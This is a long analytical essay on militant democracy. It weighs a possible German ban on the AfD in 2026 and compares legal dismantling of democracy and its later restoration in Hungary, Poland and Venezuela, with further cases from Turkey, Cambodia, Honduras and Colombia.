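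Legal measures short of a ban can help a party. Joost van Spanje and Claes de Vreese found in *The Good, the Bad and the Voter* (2015) that support for Geert Wilders's party in the Netherlands rose after a court ordered his prosecution for hate speech. They studied one politician who was free to campaign on his case, so their result is better evidence about the years a ban procedure takes than about the period after a ban.

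Bans on large parties have a discouraging record. Thai judges dissolved the former governing party, Thai Rak Thai, in May 2007, and its successor won the most seats that December. After Turkey banned Refah and then the party that replaced it, some of their politicians founded the AKP, which won a large majority in 2002 and has governed since. The AKP had dropped Refah's Islamist programme, which a defender of the ban could count as a success. But an organisation with millions of supporters can usually rebuild itself unless the state keeps repressing its members. German law would require some such repression, because it prohibits substitute organisations.

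### Does the AfD meet the tests?

Germany now faces this decision over Alternative for Germany (AfD), which began in 2013 as a party critical of the euro and grew by opposing immigration. It won 20.8 per cent at the federal election of February 2025. That May the domestic intelligence service reclassified the whole party from a suspected case of right-wing extremism to a confirmed one. The AfD sued, and on 26 February 2026 the administrative court in Cologne largely granted its request for interim relief. According to news.at, the judges were sufficiently certain that there were efforts within the AfD against the free democratic basic order, but did not think these efforts shaped the party enough to reveal an unconstitutional tendency overall. The service has treated the AfD as a suspected case since then.

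In June the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a legal campaign group, reached the opposite conclusion in a 1,500-page report. Eight people worked on it for 13 months (Towfigh Nia, 2026). They argued that the AfD wants to prosecute political opponents and to lower the legal standing of Muslims, foreigners and Germans from immigrant families. They also found that no faction in the party still publicly opposes its radicals, and that the AfD expels many members but not those with the most prominent unconstitutional views. The report comes from an advocacy group, and the AfD has not had the chance to test it in court, but its argument about factions addresses the gap that the Cologne judges identified.

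On 6 September the AfD won 43.8 per cent of the vote in Saxony-Anhalt, according to Radio Hamburg's *Senator Grote unterstützt Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, and took 39 of the 83 seats in the state parliament. The table applies the tests to the AfD, although the American tests concern criminal convictions for speech, not party bans.

| Test | Required chance of success | The AfD at the end of 2026 |
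|---|---|---|
| KPD (1956) | None | Met if its aims are unconstitutional |
| Potentiality (2017) | Possible | Met if its aims are unconstitutional |
| *Refah* (2003) | Real potential to take power soon | Arguable in Saxony-Anhalt, weaker nationally |
| *Dennis* (1951) | Depends on gravity and cost | Probably high enough, but *Dennis* concerned violent overthrow |
| *Brandenburg* (1969) | Imminent lawless action likely | Not met by campaigning for votes |

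The NPD was not banned because it had no realistic prospect of achieving its aims, but that reasoning would hardly protect the AfD, which has two-fifths of the vote in one state and a fifth nationally. The dispute is about whether the AfD as a whole seeks to undermine the democratic order. The Cologne ruling does not decide this, since it was provisional and concerned the intelligence service's label. To ban the party, at least six of the eight Constitutional Court judges hearing the case would have to find a fundamental anti-democratic tendency attributable to it. The court generally attributes leading officials' statements to their party, so the GFF's evidence about the AfD's leadership would be important.

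### The arguments for and against an application

Supporters of a ban argue that the constitution was written for a party of this kind. The International Bar Association's *Germany reckons with constitutional power to ban parties following AfD election victory* reports that, after the GFF report, more than 1,000 lawyers and legal scholars urged the Bundestag and the government to apply for a ban before it was too late. Thuringia's interior minister, the Social Democrat Georg Maier, told Deutschlandfunk (2026) that he could not be certain of winning but considered an application a constitutional duty. His view of the law is contested, since the Court treated applying as a matter of political discretion in the KPD case. His argument is stronger as one about responsibility, because the Court cannot start a case itself, and politicians who believe the evidence but do not apply prevent the judges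 from examining it.

Opponents of a ban doubt both the evidence for it and whether it would help. Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot*, a running record of the debate, reports their main objections. Boris Rhein, the Christian Democratic (CDU) premier of Hesse, warns that a case could last years and then fail, as the NPD case did. Markus Söder, who leads Bavaria's Christian Social Union (CSU), fears that a ban would create martyrs. Frauke Rostalski, a law professor on the German Ethics Council, argues that excluding the AfD instead of debating it would damage trust in the state and leave voters' concerns about migration, the economy and security unresolved. In a survey in May 2026, 47 per cent of respondents opposed a ban and 38 per cent supported one.

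Rhein's objection is serious because a failed attempt to ban the AfD would let the party claim that the highest court had cleared it. The comparison with the NPD is limited, however, because that case failed on the ground that the NPD lacked the potential to achieve its aims. Rostalski is right that a ban would not change what voters want, though that is not its purpose.

The most difficult objection is the number of voters affected. If Saxony-Anhalt's AfD deputies lost their seats, 44 deputies would remain. The Left, Social Democrats and Greens, with 24 seats between them, would then have a majority until new elections filled any constituency seats the AfD had held. The state would have disenfranchised its largest group of voters in favour of parties with well under a third of the original seats. Many of those voters would probably not accept the judgment, even after a full hearing.

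### Partial bans and funding cuts

In August 2026 Cem Özdemir, the Green premier of Baden-Württemberg, and the defence minister, Boris Pistorius, a Social Democrat, proposed a case against only the AfD's ethnic-nationalist wing. They would start with the party's associations in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. The law lets the Court limit a ban to an organisationally independent part of a party. In such a case, applicants could rely on the strongest evidence without proving a tendency in the whole party.

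But these are also the states where the AfD has the most support, so a partial ban would exclude voters where they would resent it most. It could also split the evidence in a way that weakens the case. If the four associations represent the national party, banning only them leaves the problem in place. If they do not, the national party could have expelled them, and the applicants would have to explain why it did not.

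If the AfD lost its public funding, people could still vote for it and its deputies would keep their seats. The main condition required for a ban but not for a funding cut is potentiality, which the AfD would probably meet anyway. After the Heimat judgment, Bavaria's interior minister said the hurdles to cutting a party's funding were almost as high as those for a ban, according to the Bayerische Staatsregierung. A funding case against the AfD would therefore be less drastic than a ban but hardly any easier to win, and it would not keep the party out of government.

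### The decisions of December 2026

A ban on the AfD was not on the agenda when Germany's interior ministers met in Hamburg in early December. Andy Grote, the Social Democrat who chaired the conference, wanted a joint federal and state working group to assess the evidence, as Hendrik Wüst, the CDU premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, had proposed in September. Most of the CDU and CSU preferred to wait for the Cologne court, which is due to begin its main hearing on 10 March 2027. dpa-AFX's *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum* (2026) quotes the federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, as saying that one must govern the AfD away, not ban it away.

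The ministers had meanwhile prepared for an AfD colleague by replacing their unanimity rule with a majority of 13 of the 16 states. The Bundestag also approved a reform that allows the authorities to restrict intelligence sharing with a state if vital security interests are at risk. These measures limit what an AfD minister could block or learn without taking anyone's vote away, but they do not protect people in the state the minister would help govern.

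Ulrich Siegmund, the AfD's candidate for premier of Saxony-Anhalt, was due to stand for election in the state parliament on 8 December. The outcome was still open on 3 December, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (2026). He needed 42 votes in either of the first two rounds, three more than his party had. The Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance (BSW), with five seats, planned to abstain, and 14 of the 15 CDU deputies planned to leave the chamber. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Siegmund und Angern treten an* explains that if neither round elected a premier, parliament would vote on dissolving itself. If it voted against dissolution, a simple majority would be enough in a third round.

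In that round, if the CDU's deputies stayed away, the AfD's 39 votes would beat the 24 votes of the parties to its left. If the CDU's deputies all voted with those parties for another candidate, the result would be a 39–39 tie, and the CDU's Sven Schulze would stay on as acting premier, according to ABC Color's *Ultradererecha alemana puede lograr su primer Gobierno regional en votación en Parlamento* (2026). The secret ballot made the result hard to predict. In October the AfD's candidate for president of the parliament had received 48 votes, four more than the AfD and the BSW have together.

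An AfD premier in Saxony-Anhalt would also make a later ban on the party harder to obtain and enforce. The state has four of the 69 votes in the Bundesrat, which can apply for a ban by majority vote. Authorities chosen by the state governments normally carry out a ban, although the federal interior minister can instruct them when a party operates across several states.

An application through the Bundestag needs votes from the CDU or CSU, because the Social Democrats, Greens and Left won only 269 of its 630 seats in 2025. If the Bundestag waited for the Cologne hearing and applied in spring 2027, the case would end in 2028 if it moved as fast as the SRP's, or in 2030, after the next regular federal election, if it took as long as the NPD's.

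## Dismantling democracy by law in Hungary, Poland and Venezuela

No court would have banned Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, before it returned to office in 2010. It was a conservative party that had governed Hungary from 1998 to 2002 and left office when it lost an election. Within two years it had replaced the constitution, and it stayed in power for sixteen years. Elected leaders in Poland and Venezuela also used legislation to weaken the institutions that could check them, but they began with different legal powers and broke the law more often.

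### Autocratic legalism

Executive aggrandizement is the step-by-step weakening of checks on power by an elected government. A government that does this through formally valid laws and constitutional amendments is practising autocratic legalism. The political scientist Javier Corrales first used the phrase to describe Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, and he defined the method as the use, abuse and non-use of law. Chávez used the law by having parliament pass statutes that gave him new powers, abused it by reinterpreting existing laws to suit his goals, and declined to enforce laws that stood in his way.

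Kim Lane Scheppele, a Princeton scholar who has long studied Hungary, took up the phrase in 2018 and put more emphasis on making new laws. The leaders she describes win an election, claim a mandate for sweeping change, and rewrite the rules on courts, media and elections. They leave a few weak opposition parties and critical newspapers alone, which helps them deny that they are autocrats.

Law-breaking is therefore a poor warning sign. Khaitan's *Executive aggrandizement in established democracies* reviews a collection of 38 essays on constitutions under threat and concludes that the main cases share a decline in executive accountability rather than widespread illegality. The executive has become less accountable to voters, to other state institutions, and to the press and civil society.

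Each measure can look ordinary because some respectable democracy has something like it. In Scheppele's example from electoral law, American politicians draw many of their own district boundaries, but each state draws its own map and the districts must be nearly equal in population. German districts may differ from the average by 15 per cent, but each party's share of seats still follows its share of the national vote. A government that lets politicians draw the boundaries and allows unequal districts, without the rules that compensate for each, can cite a good precedent for both practices even though the combined system is unfair.

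Governments can also find plausible reasons for changing the courts. When Orbán added judges to the Constitutional Court, he also let individual citizens bring complaints to it, so he could say that the court needed more judges to handle the extra work. Riedl, McCoy and colleagues add in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* that governments put harmless and harmful changes into the same long bill. Opposition deputies still sit in parliament and may disagree about whether democracy is in danger, which delays any alliance between them.

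### Hungary: one party with the power to amend

In April 2010 Fidesz and its small Christian Democratic ally won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats. The electoral law that gave them this bonus dated from 1990 and was not their design, as The European Conservative, a right-wing magazine, points out. But Hungary's parliament had a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members could amend the constitution, so a narrow majority of voters had given one alliance the power to change any law, including the constitution.

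Since 1995 the constitution had required four-fifths of deputies to agree on the procedure for drafting a new one. The governing parties had 263 of the 386 deputies and needed 309, so they were 46 votes short. But an ordinary amendment, which required only a two-thirds majority, could remove the four-fifths rule, and the governing parties used their own two-thirds to repeal it in July 2010.

Parliament adopted the new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, by 262 votes to 44 in April 2011, after about a month of debate. Most of the opposition stayed away from the vote. The text reserved many subjects, including elections, the courts, the prosecution service and media regulation, for "cardinal laws", which only two-thirds of the deputies present can change. A later government with a simple majority could therefore be unable to change much of what Fidesz had enacted. Schmitt had objected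 to supermajority requirements for this reason in 1932.

Fidesz took longer, about three years, to gain control of the Constitutional Court. Until 2010, a committee with one member from each parliamentary party had nominated the judges, so a government needed some opposition support. Fidesz gave itself a majority on the committee, stopped the court from reviewing most tax and budget laws, and enlarged it from 11 judges to 15. When the judges struck down laws in the meantime, parliament wrote several of those laws into the constitution, and in 2013 the Fourth Amendment barred the court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

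Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which removed the senior judges who ran many of the courts. The EU's Court of Justice found this unlawful in 2012, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026). By then the government had filled many of the senior posts. In 2013 it lifted the age limit for constitutional judges to keep five it preferred.

A new electoral law cut Hungary's parliament to 199 seats, 106 of them for single-member districts, and abolished the second round of voting. Scheppele reports in *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (2026) that some rural districts had as few as 30,000 voters and some city districts as many as 90,000. If everyone votes and there are two candidates, a candidate needs 15,001 votes to win a district of 30,000 voters and 45,001 to win one of 90,000.

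The law also adds a winning candidate's surplus votes to their party's national list. Votes for losing candidates still go to their party's list too. A candidate who wins by 20,000 votes to 15,000 takes the seat and adds another 4,999 votes to the party list. In 2014 Fidesz won 45 per cent of the vote and 133 seats, the minimum for a two-thirds majority.

### Poland: statutes and disputed appointments

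Law and Justice (PiS) won Poland's election in October 2015 with 38 per cent of the vote and 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. It could pass statutes, and President Andrzej Duda, who came from the party, would sign them. But it was about 70 votes short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution.

The fight over the Constitutional Tribunal began when the outgoing majority in the Sejm overreached. Just before the election, it chose five new judges, although two of the seats would not fall vacant until December. Duda refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm declared their elections void and chose five judges of its own on 2 December. Duda swore in four of them overnight. On 3 December the Tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been validly elected, but Duda never swore them in.

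PiS then passed a law requiring 13 of the 15 judges to sit in important cases. The Tribunal recognised only 12 judges as lawfully elected, so it could not reach 13 without admitting someone it considered unlawfully elected. In March 2016 the 12 heard a challenge to the law, relying directly on the constitution, and struck it down. The government said the judges had ignored the law they were reviewing, and it refused to publish the judgment in the official journal. When the Tribunal president's term ended that December, Duda appointed as her successor a judge whom PiS deputies had elected to the Tribunal, and the new president seated the three disputed judges. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a panel that included one of them was not a tribunal established by law.

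Once the Tribunal could no longer block it, PiS turned to the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates Poland's judges. The constitution requires 15 of the Council's members to be judges but does not specify who chooses them, and other judges had always done so. A 2017 statute gave the choice to the Sejm and cut short the sitting members' terms, which the constitution sets at four years. In 2018 PiS also lowered the retirement age for Supreme Court judges. The EU's Court of Justice ordered Poland to suspend the change, and the government complied.

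### Venezuela: from referendum to open illegality

Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 per cent of the vote, but his opponents held Congress. The 1961 constitution did not mention a constituent assembly, but in January 1999 the Supreme Court allowed a referendum on whether to call one, and voters approved. Chávez designed the rules for electing the assembly, and his supporters took about 95 per cent of the seats with about 60 per cent of the vote.

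Besides writing a constitution, the assembly declared a judicial emergency in August and claimed authority over the other branches of government. The Supreme Court accepted this, and its president, Cecilia Sosa, resigned, saying that the court had killed itself to avoid being murdered. In December 72 per cent of voters approved a constitution that abolished the senate, lengthened the president's term and allowed immediate re-election. The assembly then dissolved Congress and named new Supreme Tribunal judges under transitional rules that it had never put to the voters.

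The new Tribunal was not fully obedient. In 2002 it declined to try four officers accused over a failed coup against Chávez. Two years later a narrow majority in parliament enlarged it from 20 judges to 32 and allowed a simple majority to appoint the new ones.

The constitution also let three-fifths of parliament authorise the president to legislate by decree. Chávez obtained such enabling laws several times. In the election of September 2010, his party won 98 of 165 seats, one short of three-fifths. The outgoing parliament, whose election the opposition had boycotted, gave him decree powers for another 18 months in December, a few weeks before its term ended. This broke no rule, but voters had just denied his party the majority it needed to grant such powers.

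The party of Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, lost the parliamentary election of December 2015. The opposition won 112 of 167 seats, just enough for a two-thirds majority. The outgoing deputies filled 13 places on the Supreme Tribunal, which then suspended the election of deputies from one state, leaving the opposition short of two-thirds. When the new parliament seated those deputies anyway, the Tribunal declared all of parliament's acts void.

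In May 2017 Maduro called a new constituent assembly by decree, without the referendum that Chávez had held. Small municipalities elected the same number of members as far larger ones, occupational groups chose other members, and the opposition boycotted the vote. The company that supplied the voting machines said the official turnout figure was wrong by at least a million votes. In August the assembly took over parliament's power to legislate. It dissolved in 2020 without producing a constitution.

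The electoral authority declared Maduro the winner of the 2024 presidential election but did not publish results by polling station. Tally sheets collected by the opposition showed that he had suffered what Riedl and colleagues call a "trouncing". Venezuelan voters had not managed to remove him by lawful means when American forces captured him in January 2026 and took him to New York. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president.

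### How far the cases support Schmitt

| | Hungary from 2010 | Poland from 2015 | Venezuela from 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main legal route | Two-thirds majority in parliament | Ordinary statutes and appointments | Referendum and constituent assembly |
| First winning vote | 53% | 38% | 56% |
| Time to control the top constitutional court | About three years | About 13 months | Within a year, and again in 2004 |
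| Clearest breaches of law | Judges' retirement age, under EU law | Three judges not sworn in, judgments not published | Takeover of other branches in 1999, displacement of parliament in 2017 |

Hungary fits Schmitt's argument best. One majority controlled the constitution, the electoral law and the choice of judges, and it could cite a valid domestic rule for almost everything it did. When it broke the law, it was mostly European law, which was not part of the closed national system Schmitt described.

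Poland fits less well because PiS lacked the votes to make its acts legal and so broke the law. It succeeded through Schmitt's political premium of holding office. President Duda's refusal to swear in judges and the government's failure to publish the Tribunal's rulings took effect at once, and the Tribunal could not enforce its own rulings. With 70 more deputies, PiS could have reached the same result lawfully, and the result would have been harder to challenge afterwards.

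Khaitan sets Venezuela apart as a frontal assault on democratic institutions rather than an incremental one. This describes 1999 and 2017 well, but much of what Chávez did in between was gradual and had a basis in the new constitution. The events of 1999 support another of Schmitt's claims, that a direct popular vote can override the legality of a parliament. The assembly of 2017 supports neither of his claims, because Maduro had lost control of parliament and avoided a referendum.

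The timing of that change suggests a limit to autocratic legalism. Legal methods work for a government that keeps winning elections, even on unfair terms. Once it loses, it has to leave office or break the law. Maduro broke the law after 2015, while PiS left after losing its majority in 2023.

### Orbán loses under his own rules

Orbán also left office after the election of 12 April 2026, in which the Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz insider Péter Magyar, won 54 per cent of the vote and about 70 per cent of the seats. Fidesz won 38 per cent of the vote and 26 per cent of the seats. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar’s Constitutional Moment*, notes that this nearly reverses the 2022 result, when Fidesz won 54 per cent of the vote.

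The electoral law favoured whichever party won the countryside, and for three elections only Fidesz was able to win it. Its rivals rarely campaigned outside the big cities. Magyar spent two years campaigning in the villages, sometimes holding six or eight rallies a day, partly because the media Orbán controlled gave him no airtime. On the election-night count that Scheppele reports, Tisza won 93 of the 106 districts, five more than Fidesz had won in 2022.

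Magyar's victory counts against Schmitt's picture of a majority that permanently excludes its rivals from power. Hungary kept what Kirchheimer called the formal equal chance, because the same electoral law applied to everyone. But Magyar needed far more support than a fair system would have required. If he had won by a few points without sweeping the rural districts, he might have formed a government that could not change any cardinal law.

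### The restoration problem

Law is captured when the people it was meant to restrain control how it is made, interpreted or enforced. The restoration problem is how to undo captured law without breaking the law. In *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026), Scheppele cites research finding that, in the last thirty years, 90 per cent of countries that returned to democracy after a period of captured law slid towards autocracy again within five years.

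Orbán had given his appointees terms of six, nine or twelve years, longer than any parliament's. He had also left budget rules that let the president dissolve parliament if it did not pass a budget by 31 March. No budget could pass without the consent of the Fiscal Council, whose three members were all Orbán's appointees. Two of them could therefore have blocked the budget and allowed the president, also chosen by Fidesz, to call a new election.

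### Without an amending majority: Tusk's Poland

Donald Tusk became Polish prime minister in December 2023, but his coalition lacked the votes to override a presidential veto. Duda was still president, and in 2025 Karol Nawrocki, another candidate backed by PiS, narrowly won the election to succeed him. The government could pass few laws on the courts, and the Constitutional Tribunal could strike down any that it did pass.

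Tusk's ministers looked for ways around these obstacles. Within days of taking office they used company law to dismiss the managers of public television and radio, bypassing a council that PiS had set up to appoint them. From March 2024 the government stopped publishing the Constitutional Tribunal's judgments. In September 2024 Tusk told a meeting of lawyers in the Senate that restoring the constitutional order called for "militant democracy". He said the government would probably make mistakes and take steps that some legal authorities would not consider fully lawful, but that it still had a duty to act.

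PiS politicians said he had confessed to breaking the law. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights, which had opposed PiS's changes to the courts, had already questioned the legal basis of the media takeover.

Tusk also used the term "militant democracy" more broadly than Loewenstein had. Loewenstein defended restrictions on antidemocratic parties, and most of his examples were statutes. Tusk wanted to act against state institutions when he could not get a statute passed. His best argument is that PiS had unlawfully blocked every lawful route, so strict obedience to the law would have rewarded PiS for breaking it. He could also cite the 2021 European ruling against the disputed judges, whereas the judgment that PiS refused to publish in 2016 came from judges with a much stronger right to sit.

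But in both cases the government decided which judgments were valid. If PiS returns to office after the election due in 2027, it can say that Tusk's appointments were unlawful and ignore them too. A European ruling makes Tusk's claim stronger than PiS's would be, but it does not authorise a minister to choose the remedy.

The judges appointed since 2018 are the hardest part. The politicised National Council of the Judiciary nominated more than 2,000 of them, and voiding all their appointments would cast doubt on a huge number of divorces, convictions and contracts. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, objected to treating them as a single group and wanted some individual assessment. Scheppele calls the Commission's response to the government's first plans "highly formalist", because it held the reformers to laws that it had once told PiS not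 to pass. She reports only modest gains after nearly three years.

### With an amending majority: Magyar's Hungary

Magyar could change the constitution lawfully, and he did so quickly. On 13 July 2026 parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment by 139 votes to 6 while Fidesz boycotted the session, according to Dawn's *Hungary’s parliament okays amendment to oust president*. The amendment immediately ended President Tamás Sulyok's term. It also reintroduced a retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, barred anyone with 12 years in parliament from standing again, and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto.

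The existing constitution allowed parliament to impeach a president who broke the law, and Fidesz argues that the government avoided this route because Sulyok had done nothing unlawful. But Human Rights Watch points out that Fidesz had chosen all the judges of the Constitutional Court, which would have conducted the impeachment. Sulyok signed the amendment, and The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026) reports that he said he respected the letter of the law and had no choice. The Constitutional Court could not have examined the amendment's content because Fidesz had taken that power away in 2013.

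Fidesz had used the same technique against András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court. After he criticised its judicial reforms, Fidesz used the change of constitution to end his term early. The European Court of Human Rights later found that this had violated his rights. Yet Baka considers Sulyok's removal justified if it opens the way to a new constitutional order, according to Digi24's *Parlamentul ungar a votat modificarea Constituției, pentru demiterea președintelui țării*.

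That condition matters because the size of a government's majority does not show whether it is restoring democratic institutions or capturing them. Orbán also claimed in 2010 that voters had authorised a revolution. Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) propose a better standard in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*. The three lawyers work for the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group that often criticised Orbán. They accept that a government may remove officials with protected terms if those officials helped to erode the rule of law. But they say it must justify each removal clearly, consult widely beforehand, do no more than necessary, and let an independent procedure choose the successors.

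The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) objects that the public had only five days to comment on the amendment, although Hungarian law requires at least eight even for ordinary bills. The government gave little explanation for removing the president beyond a reference to "extraordinary authorisation by the voters".

The age limit ended the terms of four of the 15 constitutional judges, including the court's president, Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz. Human Rights Watch compares the limit to the retirement law of 2011. Fazekas and colleagues would have removed more judges by ending the terms of everyone elected without meaningful participation by the opposition. That is a better reason than age, which has nothing to do with whether a judge's appointment was fair. The age limit also left most of Orbán's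 appointees in place.

The 12-year cap on deputies is the hardest provision to defend. It will apply from the next election and, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Magyar Péternek a jog csak a politika szolgálóleánya* (2026), affects nobody in Tisza's group but half the deputies of the other parties. The newspaper supports Fidesz, but Fazekas and colleagues also find that the cap falls disproportionately on the opposition. Another amendment limits prime ministers to eight years, counted from 1990, and currently excludes only Orbán. Both rules are general in form but reduce the chances of Tisza's opponents, much as Schmitt would have predicted.

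Other parts of the amendment also restrain Tisza. The Constitutional Court can again review tax and budget laws, and its judges now elect their own president. Parliament also shortened the list of subjects that need a two-thirds majority, so a future government with a simple majority will be able to undo more of Tisza's work than Tisza could have undone of Orbán's with a simple majority. These changes make it easier to believe that the government expects to lose power one day.

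Sulyok asked the Venice Commission in May whether a president may lose office without a finding that he broke the law. The Commission postponed its opinion, which it was due to adopt on 11–12 December, as Sereg (2026) reports in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart*. The opinion, which will not be binding, also covers the entirely new constitution that the government has promised to draft with broad consultation and says it will put to a referendum.

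Scheppele lists a new electoral system among her three immediate priorities, along with the Constitutional Court and judicial checks (ECPS's *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*). Under strict proportionality, 54 per cent of the vote would have given Tisza about 107 of the 199 seats, enough to govern but 26 short of the number needed to amend the constitution on its own. Magyar would therefore have to give up the seat bonus that allowed him to undo Fidesz's changes in order to prevent another party from doing what Fidesz did in 2010.

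## Why militant democracy rarely reaches a government in office

The leaders who dismantled democracy in Hungary, Poland and Venezuela did so while in office. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo called this gradual process executive aggrandizement and distinguished it from an executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution outright. She found that executive coups had become rarer since the Cold War, while aggrandizement had become more common. Aggrandizement is harder to oppose because democratic institutions approve the changes.

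Loewenstein collected his defences for use against parties that were still trying to take power. Against a government they fail for five reasons.

### Why the tools miss

Party bans and candidate disqualifications come at the wrong stage, before a party takes office. *Designing Resistance* (Bisarya and Rogers 2023), a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, advises extreme caution in using them, partly because the direct danger arises once a party is in government. A ban may keep out a fringe party, but a party that has governed before and left office when it lost, as Fidesz did in 2002, has a record that counts against banning it.

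The government also often controls the bodies that may apply for a party ban. In Germany, a party with a majority in the Bundestag would control two of the three bodies that can apply for a national ban. To apply through the third, the Bundesrat, its opponents would need 35 of the 69 votes.

No single measure proves what a government intends. Bisarya and Rogers describe governments that keep an independent election board but give some of its powers to a new committee, a change that can look like extra care for elections. In *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), Haggard and Kaufman compared sixteen countries and found that such small steps divide and disorient the opposition. A judge would have to infer a plan from the whole series of steps, and most of the damage is done before the series is long enough to support that inference.

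By the time a court rules on banning a governing party, the judges may owe their posts to the government. The last German ban case took more than three years from application to judgment, while Law and Justice (PiS) gained control of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal in about 13 months.

Finally, a government can use the same tools against its opponents. In 2017 Cambodia's ruling party changed the law on political parties, and the interior ministry then asked the Supreme Court to dissolve the main opposition party, which had won about 44 per cent of the vote in that year's local elections. The court's president sat on the ruling party's permanent committee. The court dissolved the opposition party and barred 118 of its members from politics for five years. In 2018 the ruling party won every seat in parliament. Cambodia was not a full democracy before the ban, but the case outwardly resembled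 a militant democracy defending itself.

### Parties that do not oppose democracy openly

Ginsburg and Huq think Loewenstein's methods are suited to fighting a small, extreme group that wants to seize power and end majority rule. The politicians who worry them today have millions of voters and do not call for abolishing democracy. These politicians attack minority rights in coded language that does not break hate speech laws.

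Daly and Jones (2020), in *Parties versus democracy*, borrow the phrase "far-right lite" for parties of this kind, and ask whether anyone could have stopped PiS before it won in 2015. PiS had grown out of Solidarity, the movement that ended communist rule, and it claimed to offer a different kind of democracy. It had given some warning by attacking the courts, the media and the central bank when it led a coalition from 2005 to 2007. But it gave up power when it lost in 2007 and spent eight years in opposition. A court asked to ban it in 2010 would have had to explain why a party that had accepted electoral defeat was still a threat to democracy.

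Daly and Jones gave Alternative for Germany (AfD) as an example of a party that would be hard to fit into the rules on party bans, because it presented itself as both moderate and radical. The example is less convincing now that lawyers who want to ban the party argue that no faction in it publicly opposes the radicals. A party can therefore lose this ambiguity while it is still in opposition, though PiS and Fidesz stayed ambiguous until they governed.

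Daly and Jones see a further difficulty when a leader takes over an established party, as they think Rodrigo Duterte did in the Philippines and Donald Trump in the United States. In a two-party system, banning either party would leave voters with only one serious choice.

### One vote short: the case against the AKP

In March 2008 Turkey's chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to close the AKP, which had won 47 per cent of the vote eight months earlier and governed alone. He also wanted to ban 71 people from party politics for five years, including the prime minister, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, and the president, Abdullah Gül. He accused the party of undermining the secular state, citing its politicians' speeches and a constitutional amendment to let women wear headscarves at universities. The Court annulled that amendment in June.

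On 30 July six of the eleven judges voted to close the party, one fewer than the constitution required. Four more agreed that it had become a centre of anti-secular activity but preferred to cut its public funding, and the Court took away half of that year's payment. Under the simple-majority rule in force until 2001, the same six votes would have closed the governing party.

Two of the usual obstacles were missing, since a secularist president had appointed the prosecutor and the AKP did not yet control the Court. But the case was about religion in public life, and Erdoğan later did most of his damage in other areas. *Democracy in Trouble* (Williamson, Akor and Edgell, 2024) dates Turkey's decline from 2005, when Erdoğan began suing critics for defamation and a new law let the government restrict civil society groups. Yet Turkey's score on the democracy index used in the paper had risen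 during the AKP's first two years in office, so a judge in 2008 who cared only about democracy could have found evidence both for and against the party.

The case also gave Erdoğan a reason to change the Court. In 2010 voters approved amendments that enlarged it from 11 judges to 17 and changed how they were appointed. He had also wanted closure cases to require parliament's permission, but that clause fell three votes short there. In 2021 a chief prosecutor whom Erdoğan had appointed used the unchanged procedure to ask the Court to close the HDP, a pro-Kurdish party with the third-largest group in parliament. The HDP ran its candidates under another party's name in 2023 to avoid the risk of closure.

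Closing the AKP might have slowed Erdoğan down, but it was less likely to remove him for long, since he and his colleagues had already survived the closure of two earlier parties.

### Term limits with penalties attached

A term limit applies to good and bad presidents alike, so no one has to judge a president's intent. The president's party can still compete with another candidate. *Militant democracy and the pre-emptive constitution* (2022) treats "hardened" term limits as a form of militant democracy, designed to stop an ambitious leader just as a party ban is designed to stop an extremist party. It describes a cycle in which each evasion weakens the constitution, making the next evasion easier.

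Honduras had one of the strictest presidential term limits in the world. Under Article 239 of its constitution, any official who proposed letting a president serve again lost office at once and could not hold another for ten years. In June 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a poll on calling a constituent assembly, which his opponents saw as a way for him to stay in power. Soldiers flew him to Costa Rica, although the constitution forbids expelling a citizen, and Congress replaced him the same day.

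The limit did not stop the next president who wanted a second term. In 2012 Congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president in 2014. The chamber set aside the ban on re-election in 2015, and he won a disputed second term in 2017.

### Colombia in 2010 and El Salvador in 2025

Colombia's constitution had no eternity clause to protect its term limit. In 2009 Congress called a referendum on letting President Álvaro Uribe, then in his second term, stand for a third. The Constitutional Court blocked the referendum in February 2010 by seven votes to two. The judges found that the campaign for the referendum had broken its spending limits and that Congress had changed the question in the petition that citizens had signed.

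They also held that a third term would replace the constitution rather than amend it. The people who check a Colombian president, such as central bank directors and some senior judges, serve terms that overlap with the presidency. After twelve years, one president would have helped choose most of them.

The constitution let the Court review only the procedure by which an amendment was passed. Since 2003, however, the judges had argued that the power to amend does not include the power to replace, so a Congress that replaces the constitution commits a procedural fault by acting without authority. India's Supreme Court set a similar limit in 1973, when it held by seven votes to six that parliament may not destroy the constitution's "basic structure". Schmitt drew almost the same distinction between amending and replacing a constitution in 1928, but he did not want a court to enforce it.

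Uribe was popular and might well have won again, but he accepted the ruling. His former defence minister succeeded him.

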